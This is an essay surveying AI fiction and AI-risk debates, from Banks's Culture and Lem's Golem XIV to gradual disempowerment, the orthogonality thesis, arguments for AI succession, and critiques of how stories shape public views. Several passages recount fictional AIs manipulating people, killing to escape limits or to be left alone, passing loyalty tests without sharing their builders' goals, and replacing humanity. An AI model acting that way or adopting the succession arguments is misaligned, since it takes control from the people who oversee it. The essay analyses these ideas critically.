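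Between 1987 and 2012 Banks published a series of novels about the Culture, a spacefaring civilisation in which superintelligent AIs called Minds look after the ships and habitats. *A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994) puts its population at about 30 trillion. Its people live for 350 to 400 years, change sex if they want to, and have glands that release drugs on command. They have no laws, but a drone follows a murderer for life to make sure he doesn't kill again. Several technology founders have said they admire the novels.

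Banks defends the Culture as a society that exploits nobody. Machines too simple to be conscious do the drudgery, and human work has become indistinguishable from play. Any citizen can call a vote on anything. People can leave, though they lose access to the Culture's technology. When CNN asked Banks whether he would like to live there, he answered "Good grief yes".

He also takes Vonnegut's problem seriously, writing that people hate to feel useless as much as they hate to feel exploited. The Culture therefore lets its people supervise as much of its industry as they like. It also has an organisation called Contact, which tries to improve other civilisations and lets everyone at home feel "vicariously useful". This answer is not entirely comforting, because if the amount of supervision depends on how much people want to do, the factories probably don't need it.

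Banks also provides the best material for the opposing case. He writes that starships don't need humans to run them, and that the humans aboard have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". After a vote, machines usually carry out the decision and monitor the results, while the humans mostly act as liaison officers. There is less scope for voting on a ship, though Banks says that even the most arrogant ship will at least pretend to listen if its guests suggest a detour to watch a supernova.

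In a MetaFilter discussion, *The Culture represents the place we might hope to get to*, one commenter compares the Culture's inhabitants to the Minds' pets and says the society is egalitarian only because the Minds want it to be. Fetlińska's *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series* treats machines as the protagonists of the novel *Excession* (1996) and quotes the critic David Pattie's remark that its main plot takes place over the humans' heads.

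In The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, the critic Alan Jacobs argues that the Minds hold all the power, and notes that they even invented the Culture's language to shape how its speakers think. In *Look to Windward* (2000), the Culture's Contact section secretly interferes in a caste society and sets off a civil war that kills billions. Jacobs infers from this that the Minds are good at managing people who speak their language and use their drugs, but much worse at predicting anyone else. He also points to a concert in the same novel. Every citizen could hear it in a perfect simulation, yet people want real seats so badly that they reinvent money to get them.

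Calling the Culture's humans pets isn't quite fair, since they can read, argue and refuse to take part in a war. When the Culture went to war with the Idirans, a religious empire, the minority that voted against the war declared itself neutral, and part of that minority never fully rejoined. But ships voted as well as people, so the episode doesn't show that humans could win a disagreement with the Minds. The humans rely on the Minds' goodwill, much as Butler's future humans rely on their machines, except that Butler expected the machines to need people.

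The Culture might count as an existential catastrophe because its people could probably never take back control, although almost anyone alive today would be healthier and freer there. That judgment depends largely on why control matters. If people want control only as protection from bad treatment, reliably kind Minds make it unnecessary, and the main worry is how anyone could know that the Minds will stay kind. If deciding one's own future is valuable in itself, kindness cannot make up for losing it. Banks seems to hold the first view, and Jacobs seems closer to the second.

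### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control without any machine taking it from them. They say that economies, governments and cultures mostly give people roughly what they want, both because people vote and choose what to buy and because none of these systems can function without human work and thought. They think the second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has seen what happens when it no longer applies.

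In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies supply what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI did the work, most of that money would go to others, and companies would gradually shift to producing what those others wanted. Governments also need people, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue and can give their citizens less attention. They expect a state that lived on taxes from AI companies to behave similarly. It would also have automated police, which wouldn't refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

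The state could support people by taxing the AI companies and sharing out the money, but citizens would then depend on the state for everything while the state no longer depended on them. The researchers call this shifting the burden, and they think attempts to protect people in one area will often weaken them in another.

The researchers distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, or even get richer, while their influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people can't compete with AI for land and energy, and struggle to meet basic needs. The researchers compare them to cattle on an industrial farm. Butler's image is similar, but his farmer is cheerful.

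Fiction anticipated much of the first outcome. In Asimov's story, prosperity hides the loss of control, as Kulveit and colleagues think economic growth might. They also expect people to stop developing skills that AI will soon surpass, which would speed up their replacement. Gay gives up music for the same reason in Williamson's 1947 story. The second outcome is largely missing from these works. Forster's characters die because the Machine breaks, but the machines never stop feeding people because somebody else can pay more for the energy.

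The biggest omission in these stories is competition. Forster has one Machine, a single directive governs all the humanoids, and Asimov's four Machines cooperate. Nobody in these worlds has a rival who would gain by giving machines more control. Kulveit and colleagues make rivalry the main reason that people can't stop handing over control. A company that insists on human oversight loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that holds back may end up weaker than its neighbours. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents.

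Some of the writers touch on rivalry. Williamson begins with a firm driving a competitor out of business, but the humanoids win within days, which ends the competition. In Vonnegut's novel, war first empties the factories of workers. Banks says that the Culture's founders broke away from states and corporations, the stage at which rivalry would have mattered most, but then says the history is too complicated to tell. The war stories, from Čapek's onwards, deal with rivalry better.

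The omission affects what a reader would try to fix. Sledge's mistake was a badly written directive, which suggests that builders should write a better one. In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, every AI could do exactly what its owner wanted and people would still lose influence. Better instructions wouldn't be enough, and rival companies and countries would have to agree on limits. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this.

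Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks this kind of scenario is unlikely to unfold as described. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes matters worse but none that would slow the process, and that the society they describe moves towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects that people would notice, organise and fight about it, possibly well before the technology arrived. Vonnegut and Asimov both included opposition movements in their stories, though both movements fail.

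Jedlička is right that people rarely accept upheaval passively, and Kulveit and colleagues show only that resistance would be difficult, not that it would fail. But Jedlička's historical examples come from times when employers and governments needed people. Strikes work because employers lose something when workers stop working. People would therefore have the best chance of resisting early on, while others still need their work.

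## Stories in which machines refuse war, leave, or inherit the future

The machines in the stories so far take a lot of interest in people, whether they kill them or forbid them ordinary activities such as football. In other stories, machines are much less interested in people. A computer built for war decides that other things are more worth thinking about, or goes somewhere people can't follow, or keeps civilisation running after people have died out. These endings are gentler than Skynet's and some are hopeful, but in most of them humans are still obsolete.

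### The strategist that lost interest

*Golem XIV* (1981), by the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem, which appears in full in the English volume *Imaginary Magnitude*, begins with almost the same situation as *Colossus*. The American government wants a single computer to direct its military, political and economic strategy, and builds a facility for it under the Rocky Mountains. A bestselling sociologist warns that the machine will rule humanity, perhaps through a secret agreement with a Russian computer, which is more or less the plot of *Colossus*. The Soviet Union denies building such a computer, and the Pentagon takes the denial as proof that the Soviets are building one.

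The engineers build obedience into the computers as a drive, much as evolution built sexual desire into people, so that the computers can't argue themselves out of it. Professor Patch objects that a sufficiently intelligent machine could come to question any principle its builders had given it, and officials ridicule him. The government spends $276 billion on the computers, which turn out to be more interested in philosophy than in war. Golem XII estimates a general's intelligence and refuses to work with him. The government dismantles it, but its successor, Golem XIV, announces that it has no interest in American military supremacy or in America's place in the world. Honest Annie, whose name is short for "annihilator", stops answering anybody after nine months of education. Another computer says that the best guarantee of peace is universal disarmament, and a general tries to attack it.

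Golem and Annie go on permanent loan to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Golem gives lectures. *Instructions*, an extract on Lem.pl, the author's official website, sets out the rules for visitors. Golem has no personality, thinks more than a million times faster than a person, and may end a session without explanation. Usually only a tenth to a hundredth of it takes part in a session. It doesn't wish to hurt or humiliate anyone, but it does point out errors in logic.

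In its first lecture, Golem compares humanity to a traveller at a crossroads. If people accept help from a higher intelligence, they will receive the results of knowledge they can't understand and be like children who never grow up. If they want to understand it, they must rebuild themselves until nothing of the natural human being is left. They could also stay where they are, but they would know what they were missing and feel like prisoners. Golem expects people to rebuild themselves, so gradually that they won't mourn much.

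Golem also tells its audience that they secretly counted on a war with a machine because they enjoy life-and-death struggles. It suspects that their fear of a tyrant computer hides a hope that someone will relieve them of their freedom. It says people may smash the machine if they like: "It will not counterattack; it will not even defend itself."

A group called the Humanity Salvation Squad takes up the offer and plans to drive a truck full of dynamite under the building. The truck's brakes jam, then the radio detonator fails. Two of the plotters get meningitis, and a fire burns their replacements. Finally, the dynamite explodes during loading and kills four people. One plotter maps the accidents and finds that they are moving steadily outward from the institute.

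The book's narrator, who used to arrange Golem's lectures, believes that Annie was responsible and that she wasn't angry. He compares her to someone working at a desk who waves a fly away twice and then swats it, without asking what the fly wanted. The survivors build an atom bomb to blackmail the government into destroying both machines. Before they can use it, the computers draw an unusual amount of power for nine minutes one night and never speak again. The narrator thinks they have left, because they could not develop further on Earth and because Golem saw no point in helping people who defend themselves against help. The public is relieved and soon forgets about them.

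Golem's promise not to defend itself therefore covers only Golem. Annie is just as bored by war, yet four people die because they kept disturbing her. So a machine that doesn't want to rule people may still be dangerous to anyone who gets in its way. Her behaviour fits instrumental convergence better than HAL's does, since she has no orders to carry out and no quarrel with anyone, and only wants to be left alone to think.

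The narrator also says that Golem considered violence senseless rather than immoral, as a mathematician would if someone tried to make a triangle fit by force. This makes Golem the opposite of Colossus, which has an ideal order and enforces it. But Golem's view is a fragile basis for peace, because a machine that shared it would have no reason to hold back if force could solve its problem.

Lem writes on Lem.pl that many of Golem's opinions about evolution are exaggerated versions of his own, but that he doesn't share its view that human emotions are redundant. He didn't intend the lectures as advice. He says nobody could seriously propose that human beings abandon being human, and he wants readers to take the machine's farewell as tongue-in-cheek.

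### The game with no winner

John Badham's film *WarGames* (1983) opens with a drill in which American officers believe they have received a real order to launch nuclear missiles. More than a fifth of the crews fail to launch. The military treats this as a fault and replaces the officers, the only part of the system that had shown any reluctance, with a computer.

David Lightman, a schoolboy searching by telephone for unreleased computer games, connects to the machine by accident and chooses Global Thermonuclear War. The program, which its designer Stephen Falken named Joshua after his dead son, starts to play. When David later asks whether this is a game or real, Joshua asks what the difference is. It fills the military's screens with a Soviet attack, and the generals nearly retaliate before Falken and David persuade them that the missiles don't exist. Joshua is still trying to finish the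 game and begins working out the launch codes for the real American missiles.

David stops it by having Joshua play noughts and crosses against itself, and every game is a draw. Joshua then runs through all its nuclear war plans, finds no winner in any of them, and concludes that "the only winning move is not to play". It offers Falken a game of chess instead.

At the end of the film, Joshua's goal is still to win. It has learned that one particular game can't be won, but it hasn't become kinder. If one side could destroy nearly all the other's missiles in a surprise attack and shoot down the rest, the search could have found a winning plan, and nothing in the film suggests that Joshua would have declined to use it. In 1983, people were debating whether a country could gain that ability. President Ronald Reagan, who watched the film soon after its release, had proposed a missile shield less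 than three months earlier.

### Why intelligence might bring peace, and why it might not

It is reasonable to argue that more intelligent opponents should fight less. War destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually some settlement that both would prefer. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why states so often fail to reach one. Two of his explanations are that states misjudge each other because each hides its strength and exaggerates its determination, and that neither can trust the other to keep a bargain once the balance of power changes. Intelligent machines might handle both problems better, particularly if they could inspect each other's workings.

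But a settlement reflects the strength of whoever is bargaining. Colossus and Guardian make peace very quickly, and the people of both countries get no say. Fearon's argument is a reason to expect peace between powerful machines, but a much weaker reason to expect them to treat people well, because people would have little to bargain with.

Many readers want these stories to show that a sufficiently intelligent mind would see that killing is wrong. The philosopher Nick Bostrom rejects the general form of this hope in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could be brilliant at all of these and have no final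 goal except calculating the digits of pi or making paper clips.

The argument for the thesis is that reasoning can tell an agent what will happen if it launches the missiles, but whether that outcome is a reason to launch depends on what the agent already wants. An engineer could in theory give a very good planner a different goal without making it any worse at planning. Bostrom allows some exceptions, since a very simple mind couldn't hold a complicated goal, and an agent that wanted to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long.

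Some philosophers think that reason rules out certain goals. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference was irrational, however well the man planned around it. If cruelty is irrational in the same way, a perfectly rational machine would not be cruel. Bostrom replies that his thesis concerns intelligence in the narrower sense, and that a machine could have some defect of reason or moral understanding and still plan well enough to take over the world. His reply seems right for practical purposes, because a machine doesn't need to be perfectly rational to be dangerous.

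*WarGames* is consistent with the thesis because Joshua keeps its goal and changes only its plan. *Golem XIV* is much harder to reconcile with it. Its machines have different designs, but they all lose interest in national power as they become more intelligent, as if such goals were something to outgrow. Bostrom thinks an intelligent agent would normally protect its goals from change. An agent that truly wants American supremacy can foresee that losing this desire would make American supremacy less likely, so it has a reason to keep the desire.

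A less flattering possibility is that Golem's builders never gave it the goal they thought they had. They tested the early machines for loyalty, but a machine can pass such a test without wanting what its builders want, and nobody finds out until it is powerful enough to refuse. On that reading, the Pentagon failed to control what its computers cared about and was lucky that most of them cared about philosophy.

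The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones people are likely to build. It allows for a peaceful superintelligence as well as a murderous one. But it implies that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee peaceful goals, so anyone who finds comfort in Golem or Joshua has to explain why a real machine would have the right goals to begin with.

### Machines that leave

The head of OpenAI has invoked Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013). In the film, Theodore Twombly writes other people's personal letters for a living. He is lonely and close to divorce when he installs a new operating system, which reads a book of baby names in a fraction of a second and names itself Samantha. She sorts his email and makes him laugh, and they fall in love. She also quietly sends a selection of his letters to a publisher, who accepts them.

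Samantha develops much faster than Theodore. She and other operating systems simulate the dead philosopher Alan Watts and communicate with him without words. After she disappears for an upgrade and returns, Theodore asks whether she talks to anyone else. She is talking to 8,316 others at that moment and is in love with 641 of them. She insists that this doesn't make her love him less. Soon afterwards, all the operating systems leave together. Samantha compares their relationship to a book she loves but now reads so slowly that the spaces between the words are almost endless.

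In *Her*, Theodore discovers that the most important relationship of his life was a passing stage for Samantha, his operating system. Nobody loses a war, a job or a right, and he ends the film a little wiser, writing an apology to his former wife and watching the sunrise with a friend whose operating system has also left. The film adds a possibility to Cave and Dihal's idea of alienation, which is that artificial friends will come to prefer each other to humans.

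The film is less convincing about the company that sold Samantha. It had presumably sold millions of copies, yet when they leave, the owners, the customers' lawyers and the government don't react. Jonze can leave them out because he is making a love story, but this lets him avoid saying whether people could have stopped the departure or would have been wise to try.

In William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), dedicated police enforce limits on how intelligent an AI may become. Wintermute, an AI owned by a rich and decaying family, hires the hacker Case through intermediaries to help it merge with another AI, Neuromancer, and escape those limits. It manipulates everyone it needs, and when the police arrest Case, it kills the officers.

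The merger succeeds, and Case expects the world to change. The new mind tells him it has become the whole matrix, Gibson's worldwide computer network. Case asks whether it now runs the world, and it answers that things aren't different. It has detected signals from another mind of its own kind near Alpha Centauri and has someone to talk to. Case spends his fee on a new pancreas and liver and goes back to work.

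Golem, Samantha and the merged AI all leave human society more or less as they found it, which is the weakest point in stories of departure. An AI that leaves Earth alone gives up Earth's energy and metals, and leaves behind people who may build a rival. If it wanted to think as much as possible, it would have some reason to use those resources first. Jonze avoids the difficulty by sending the operating systems somewhere beyond matter, and Lem by having Golem's narrator admit that he doesn't know where Golem went. People could also build another AI after the first one leaves. Theodore's city still has the same programmers after Samantha's departure, and they know that the product sells.

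### Machines that inherit

At the end of *R.U.R.*, a new robot couple inherits the Earth after robots have murdered humanity. Other writers made the succession more peaceful. Machines usually come across as welcome heirs when somebody else is to blame for the human deaths, as in Maynard's category of inheritance.

John W. Campbell published "The Last Evolution" in Amazing Stories in 1932, long before he, as an editor, wanted humanity to have a chance against Williamson's humanoids. A machine narrates the story. People and machines are living as partners when invaders arrive from another star with weapons that kill all living things. Two human scientists work with the machines until their deaths, and the machines continue without them. The machines eventually design beings of pure energy, which end the invasion. These beings surpass the machines in turn, and the narrator is the last of its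 type.

Campbell presents all this as progress. The machines are loyal, grieve for their makers and win the war that people were losing. Without the invaders, the same events would be a story about people who built their own replacements. The invasion lets Campbell have machines replace people without asking who wanted that to happen.

In Clifford Simak's *City* (1952), a set of linked stories, nearly all of humanity chooses to leave Earth for Jupiter after explorers there find that people can take the form of a native creature with far sharper senses and a deeper happiness. On Earth, a man has already given dogs the power of speech, and robots act as their hands. Jenkins, a robot butler who has served one family for generations, raises the dogs to believe that no animal should kill another. Thousands of years later, dog scholars argue about whether Man ever existed, and some think such a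 creature is so improbable that it must be a myth.

Jenkins protects the dogs' peace from the few remaining humans. When a boy invents the bow and arrow and kills a bird, Jenkins concludes that people would always take up killing again, so he leads the humans away into another world. Then ants begin to cover the Earth with an enormous building. Jenkins wakes a man from suspended sleep to ask how people used to deal with ants, and the man tells him about poison. Jenkins decides it is better to lose a world than to go back to killing.

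*City* is the most attractive of the inheritance stories because the heirs are better than the people they replace at living in peace, which people also value. But the dogs' peace depends on a robot who decides, without asking them, what they may know. The dogs also lose the planet, because refusing to kill keeps them and the robots safe only from neighbours who also refuse.

Isaac Asimov's "The Last Question" (1956) has no conflict between humans and machines. In 2061 two drunk technicians make a five-dollar bet on whether anyone can reverse entropy, the gradual running down of the universe. They ask the computer Multivac, which replies that it has too little data for a meaningful answer. Over trillions of years, people spread through the galaxies, give up their bodies and put the same question to larger and larger computers. As the stars go out, the last human minds merge with the final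 computer. The computer later works out the answer, but nobody is left to hear it, so it demonstrates the answer by saying "Let there be light".

It's hard to say who has replaced whom at the end of Asimov's story. The computer contains every human mind and is still working on a question that people asked, but people have been doing less and less of the thinking since the second scene. Their disappearance feels like completion because Asimov makes it voluntary and very slow, and because the computer cares about the one problem that matters to everybody.

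Ted Chiang's "Catching Crumbs from the Table", which the journal *Nature* published in 2000, is written as an editorial in a scientific journal of the future. The journal has received no original research for 25 years. "Metahumans", people whose minds were altered before birth, do all the science and share it directly between their brains, and the versions they put into human language are crude summaries. Human scientists have become interpreters who study metahuman papers and devices to try to work out what the metahumans already know.

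Nobody in Chiang's story is poor or oppressed, and metahuman medicine has cured many diseases. But a treatment can make an embryo metahuman, so parents must choose between a child they will never understand and a child whose potential they have held back. Golem presented humanity with much the same choice, and in Chiang's story some people have chosen each option. Chiang's editor tries hard to be cheerful. He argues that interpretation is honest work and might lead to a way of gradually raising adult humans to the metahuman level, which the metahumans have no reason to look for. He adds that the people who created the metahumans were no cleverer than his readers, a remark that can be read as encouraging or deeply sad.

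In Greg Egan's *Diaspora* (1997), most of the people alive in the thirtieth century are software, running in hidden computers called polises. Some have human ancestors and some never had a body. When the citizens of one polis learn that radiation from colliding stars will soon devastate the Earth, two of them borrow robot bodies and go to warn the "fleshers" who still live there. They offer to copy the fleshers into software. Many refuse, suspecting a trick to make them give up their bodies, and most of those die. Egan's successors are curious, funny and often kind. He treats what a mind is made of as unimportant and never presents the polises as a decline from humanity, but as in Campbell's story, the successors inherit the future only after a disaster from space.

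In Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005), humans are displaced without an invasion. Over three generations of one family, automated companies and altered minds develop a form of trade called Economics 2.0, which no ordinary human mind can take part in. The descendants of these systems take the inner planets apart to build computers, so people have to move outward, first to Saturn and later to another star. The characters don't see the new minds as grateful heirs and call them the Vile Offspring.

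Unlike the people in the stories of comfortable obsolescence, Stross's characters lose the Earth because something else can make more profitable use of it. This is close to the absolute disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The Offspring may not hate anyone, but they are better at business, and the family that helped start the process made several generous and reasonable decisions.

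### The argument for letting machines succeed us

Some people argue in earnest for what Campbell and Asimov imagined. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the best-known version in *Mind Children* (1988). He points out that people already pass on both genes and culture, and that culture now matters more and changes far faster. Culture has so far needed human brains to carry it, but he expects it to leave biology behind once machines can carry and extend it by themselves. He compares this to a theory of the origin of life in which an early system of heredity built the first genes, which then displaced it. Moravec thinks people should see intelligent machines as children, who will support their parents for a while and then seek their own fortunes as the parents fade away.

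Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on how machines learn by trial and error, made a similar case in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*. He has since put the argument in four steps: no single authority speaks for humanity or can enforce one policy; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates; they won't stop at the human level; and in the long run the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power. Sutton concludes that succession is inevitable and that people should prepare for it and take some pride in it.

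Even if all four steps are true, they show only that succession will happen, so Sutton needs a separate argument that it is good. Death is inevitable too, and people still try to postpone it. Kulveit and colleagues also treat the first step as the problem to solve.

Derek Shiller makes a moral case for letting artificial beings replace humans in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He starts from the widely held view that people have a strong moral reason to make the future much better if they can do so with little sacrifice. Artificial beings might live far happier and richer lives than humans and use fewer resources. If so, he argues, people should create them and let them take humanity's place, perhaps by having no more children. He doesn't propose killing anyone. Anyone who rejects his conclusion has to explain why it should matter so much that future people are human.

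The philosopher Bernard Williams gave one reply in *The Human Prejudice*. He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without us, and a human being who finds their reasoning persuasive. Williams thought the right question to ask that person was which side he was on. People can be loyal to humanity without believing it is the most important thing in the universe, just as parents can be loyal to their child without believing that child is the best one. This reply is weaker against Moravec, who says the machines are family, than against a proposal to hand the world to strangers.

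The more serious reply is that the successor may lack anything worth valuing. Shiller's case depends on the artificial beings having good lives, which requires them to be conscious. Nobody knows how to test a machine for consciousness, and competition favors capable machines whether or not they feel anything. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes a possible society full of technological marvels but with nobody to enjoy them, which he calls "a Disneyland without children". Ray Bradbury had imagined a small version in "There Will Come Soft Rains" (1950), in which an automated house goes on cooking breakfast, running baths and reading poetry aloud for a family killed in a nuclear war.

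Consciousness alone might not be enough either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues in *Value Is Fragile* (2009) that what people care about has many parts, and that leaving out one could spoil the rest. For example, a mind that shared every other human value but never got bored might find the single best experience and repeat it until the stars went out. This worry is hard to dismiss because, under the orthogonality thesis, intelligence won't restore the missing part.

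Some defenders of succession accept this. Daniel Faggella, who writes about a "worthy successor", says that humanity should hand over only to an AI that is conscious and will keep creating new forms of value. The disagreement then becomes largely a practical one about whether anybody could verify in time that an AI meets these conditions, and about what people alive now are entitled to refuse.

Fiction is a poor guide to the question of verification, because a successor that tells its own story, as Campbell's does, needs a voice, and readers naturally assume that a voice belongs to someone. Jenkins misses his family, and Samantha says she is in love. Lem is unusual in giving a successor a voice and having it deny that there is a person behind it. His Golem tells visiting philosophers that it is "Nobody" and that it uses the word "I" only because human language requires it. It says the best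 description of it is two thousand years old, and quotes St Paul on the man who speaks every human and angelic language but, having no love, is only a tinkling cymbal.

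## The view that these stories mislead the public

Critics of AI fiction think audiences routinely draw conclusions about machines from storytelling techniques, for example by believing that Samantha has feelings because she talks about them. They disagree about how this misleads people. Some say the stories make people afraid of machines that don't exist, so they overlook the harm that real ones already do. Others say the stories make a real danger look like entertainment, or teach people to watch for the wrong signs.

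The Royal Society and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns about existential risk from AI, both dislike the use of the Terminator to illustrate articles about AI. The Royal Society found that many British news outlets chose it for articles about AI safety. The team behind the society's project on AI stories included the picture in a presentation for the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, and complained of getting "really tired" of it. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's Futures programme, recalls in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that every article about the institute's early work on AI risk "had a Terminator in it". The society worries that such pictures frighten people about the wrong technology, while the institute worries that they misrepresent a danger it wants people to take seriously.

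### The case that fiction inflates the danger

The Royal Society's 2018 report argues that most people know little about AI, so they base their expectations on the applications they have tried and the stories they have heard. Those stories mostly deal with a very small part of AI research, or with achievements that the society thought were decades or even centuries away. The report drew on four workshops attended by more than 150 people, including AI researchers, literary scholars, journalists and politicians.

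A frightening story about robots can therefore take up attention that other problems need. The society's examples are biased or inaccurate automated decisions, loss of privacy and unreliable digital infrastructure. These were already causing trouble in 2018, but they are hard to dramatise. If a bank's software wrongly rejects loan applications from one part of a city, there is no villain, and most of the applicants never find out what happened. Debates about work that deal only with robots replacing people similarly overlook new kinds of business, which can also change or remove jobs.

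Lawmakers may believe the stories, or respond to them because voters believe them. The society warns that lawmakers could then stifle a useful technology with heavy regulation, or spend years writing unnecessary rules. Exaggerated hopes do damage too. They can draw research money into whichever field is fashionable, and people may lose confidence in the technology when it disappoints them. In 1954 the head of the American atomic agency promised electricity "too cheap to meter", and people were still citing this as an inflated claim decades later.

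The Royal Society recognizes that writers can also imagine friendly machines. Its *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), which announced the report, contrasts the Terminator with Doraemon, a plump robot cat who befriends people in Japanese fiction. It calls for more varied stories to "secure public confidence" in the technology's potential. That aim isn't quite the same as informing people, because more reassuring stories would also mislead them if some of the fears are justified.

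One of the society's own examples also supports the view that fear can be useful. Some workshop participants thought alarm about nuclear power had been partly helpful because it led the people working on the technology to make safety part of their culture.

*Strong and weak AI narratives* (Bory, Natale and Katzenbach, 2024) makes the complaint more precise by distinguishing two kinds of narrative. A strong narrative credits AI with humanlike or superhuman abilities, while a weak one deals with existing systems that do particular jobs, such as translating or recognising faces. Both kinds appear in fiction and in news coverage. Steven Soderbergh's thriller *Kimi* (2022), about a voice assistant and surveillance, is a weak narrative, while newspapers often produce strong ones by discussing real chatbots as if they were turning into people.

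In 2022, Google asked an engineer, Blake Lemoine, to test its language model LaMDA for discriminatory or hateful output. He became convinced that it was sentient, compared it to a child of seven or eight, and published his conversations with it. Google rejected the claim and fired him. Bory and colleagues point out that the publicity still made LaMDA look impressive, since it had persuaded an engineer. TechRadar's *Science fiction sold us "good" AI* suggests that friendly robots in fiction have encouraged people to see chatbots as human, though other things contribute too. If so, films can mislead people even when they don't frighten them.

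Bory and colleagues see the same emphasis in the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter warned of nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Bory and colleagues object that the warning draws attention away from the problems existing systems already cause, including discrimination, fake images and the use of artists' work without permission, though they don't say such an outcome is impossible. They also distrust the wealthy men who present themselves as humanity's rescuers.

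In *AI, science (fiction) and the need for a human-centric approach in academia*, Hermann (2024), a political scientist who studies science fiction, notes that some of the people who warn about AI are also building it. She leaves open whether their warnings are partly marketing. She also thinks that Skynet stands for oppressive systems of any kind, so a viewer who takes it as a forecast about computers misses much of the point. *Fictionalizing the Robot and Artificial Intelligence* describes a film about household robot slaves as a tale about underprivileged humans, and calls the "import" of such fiction into reality "useless and unproductive".

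Some legal writers argue that decades of murderous machines on screen have made audiences think badly of AI, and that policymakers should allow for this before they pause AI development or require companies to get a licence for it. A temporary pause might become permanent, because people tend to prefer whatever arrangement they already have. Licences could slow innovation and make a country's companies less competitive.

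This advice is difficult to follow, because nobody knows how large an allowance to make. The preference for existing arrangements could favour either side, since it would equally protect a system in which companies need no licence. And the source of a fear doesn't settle whether the fear is justified. Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, writes of the "fictional origins" of AI as an existential risk, but people can get a true belief from a silly film. A lawmaker who judges the arguments for a pause on their merits doesn't need to discount them further because of *The Terminator*.

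Not every influential story comes from fiction. In *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, Boine argues that the stories policymakers tell themselves determine what regulation covers, and one of her examples is the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik.

Experiments can test the claim that dramatic fears crowd out present harms. Bory and colleagues' own reading of policy documents gives some reason to doubt it, at least for legislation. They find that politicians introduce AI in very grand terms. A draft report for the European Parliament suggested thinking of it as a fifth element after air, earth, water and fire. But they find no clear reference to strong AI in the risks that the European Union's AI Act identifies. The Act deals with threats to health, safety and fundamental rights in areas such as education, public services and border control. The grand language may have helped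 put AI on the agenda, and it didn't stop the drafters from addressing ordinary harms.

### The case that fiction hides the danger

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) writes that when he tried to introduce people to the subject of advanced AI, more than half the time they first asked whether he meant something like *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He uses the term *generalization from fictional evidence* for drawing conclusions about the real world from events invented for a story. In *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, Nesov, Ravid and steven0461 trace the phrase to a talk he gave in 2003.

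Yudkowsky thinks people treat films as precedents rather than prophecies. When they hear about a plan to build a very intelligent machine, they object that this led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, much as they might cite a historical event such as the fall of an Italian city-state.

Yudkowsky once caught himself doing something similar. During a discussion of whether connecting brains to computers would make people much more intelligent, someone mentioned a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who had this technology and didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending his view with facts from a novel.

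Even a careful novelist can't write a forecast as a story. A forecaster can list several possibilities and say how likely each one is, but a novelist has to choose one. Yudkowsky imagines a hero who enters an alien spacecraft carrying a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%. Such a story is unreadable, so writers settle the details, and every detail they add makes the whole story less likely. If a plot requires ten independent developments and each has a 70% chance of happening, the chance of all ten is less than 3%. But because the story has a single title, it is easy to discuss as if it were a single possibility.

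Yudkowsky also puts this in terms of information. One bit of evidence halves a list of equally likely possibilities. Suppose, for illustration, that machines keeping people in capsules is one possibility among 2 to the power of 100. An investigator would need 98 bits of evidence to shorten the list to four, and only two more to identify the right one. Almost all the evidence is therefore needed just to justify considering capsules. People who start by asking whether *The Matrix* will come true have skipped that step, and they may never think of the other possibilities.

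Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, describes a *good-story bias*, in which people tend to find a catastrophe more plausible if it would make a good story, because good stories are the ones they have come across. He asks when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly dies out, with no warning and no successor. He thinks such an extinction may be much more probable than heroes driving off an army of robots, but it "wouldn't be much fun to watch".

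Films show people a very unusual set of disasters, in which machines reveal their intentions early, make mistakes and leave enough survivors to form a resistance. Skynet's implausibly long war is an example. Someone who has learned about AI from such films might reasonably expect a period in which people know they are under attack and can still win. That expectation could be more harmful than excessive fear, because people may think it is safe to wait.

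The good-story bias is a reason to distrust how often fiction shows each outcome, but it can't be used to estimate how likely those outcomes are. Sudden extinction doesn't become more likely because it would make a dull film, so anyone who expects it still needs a separate argument.

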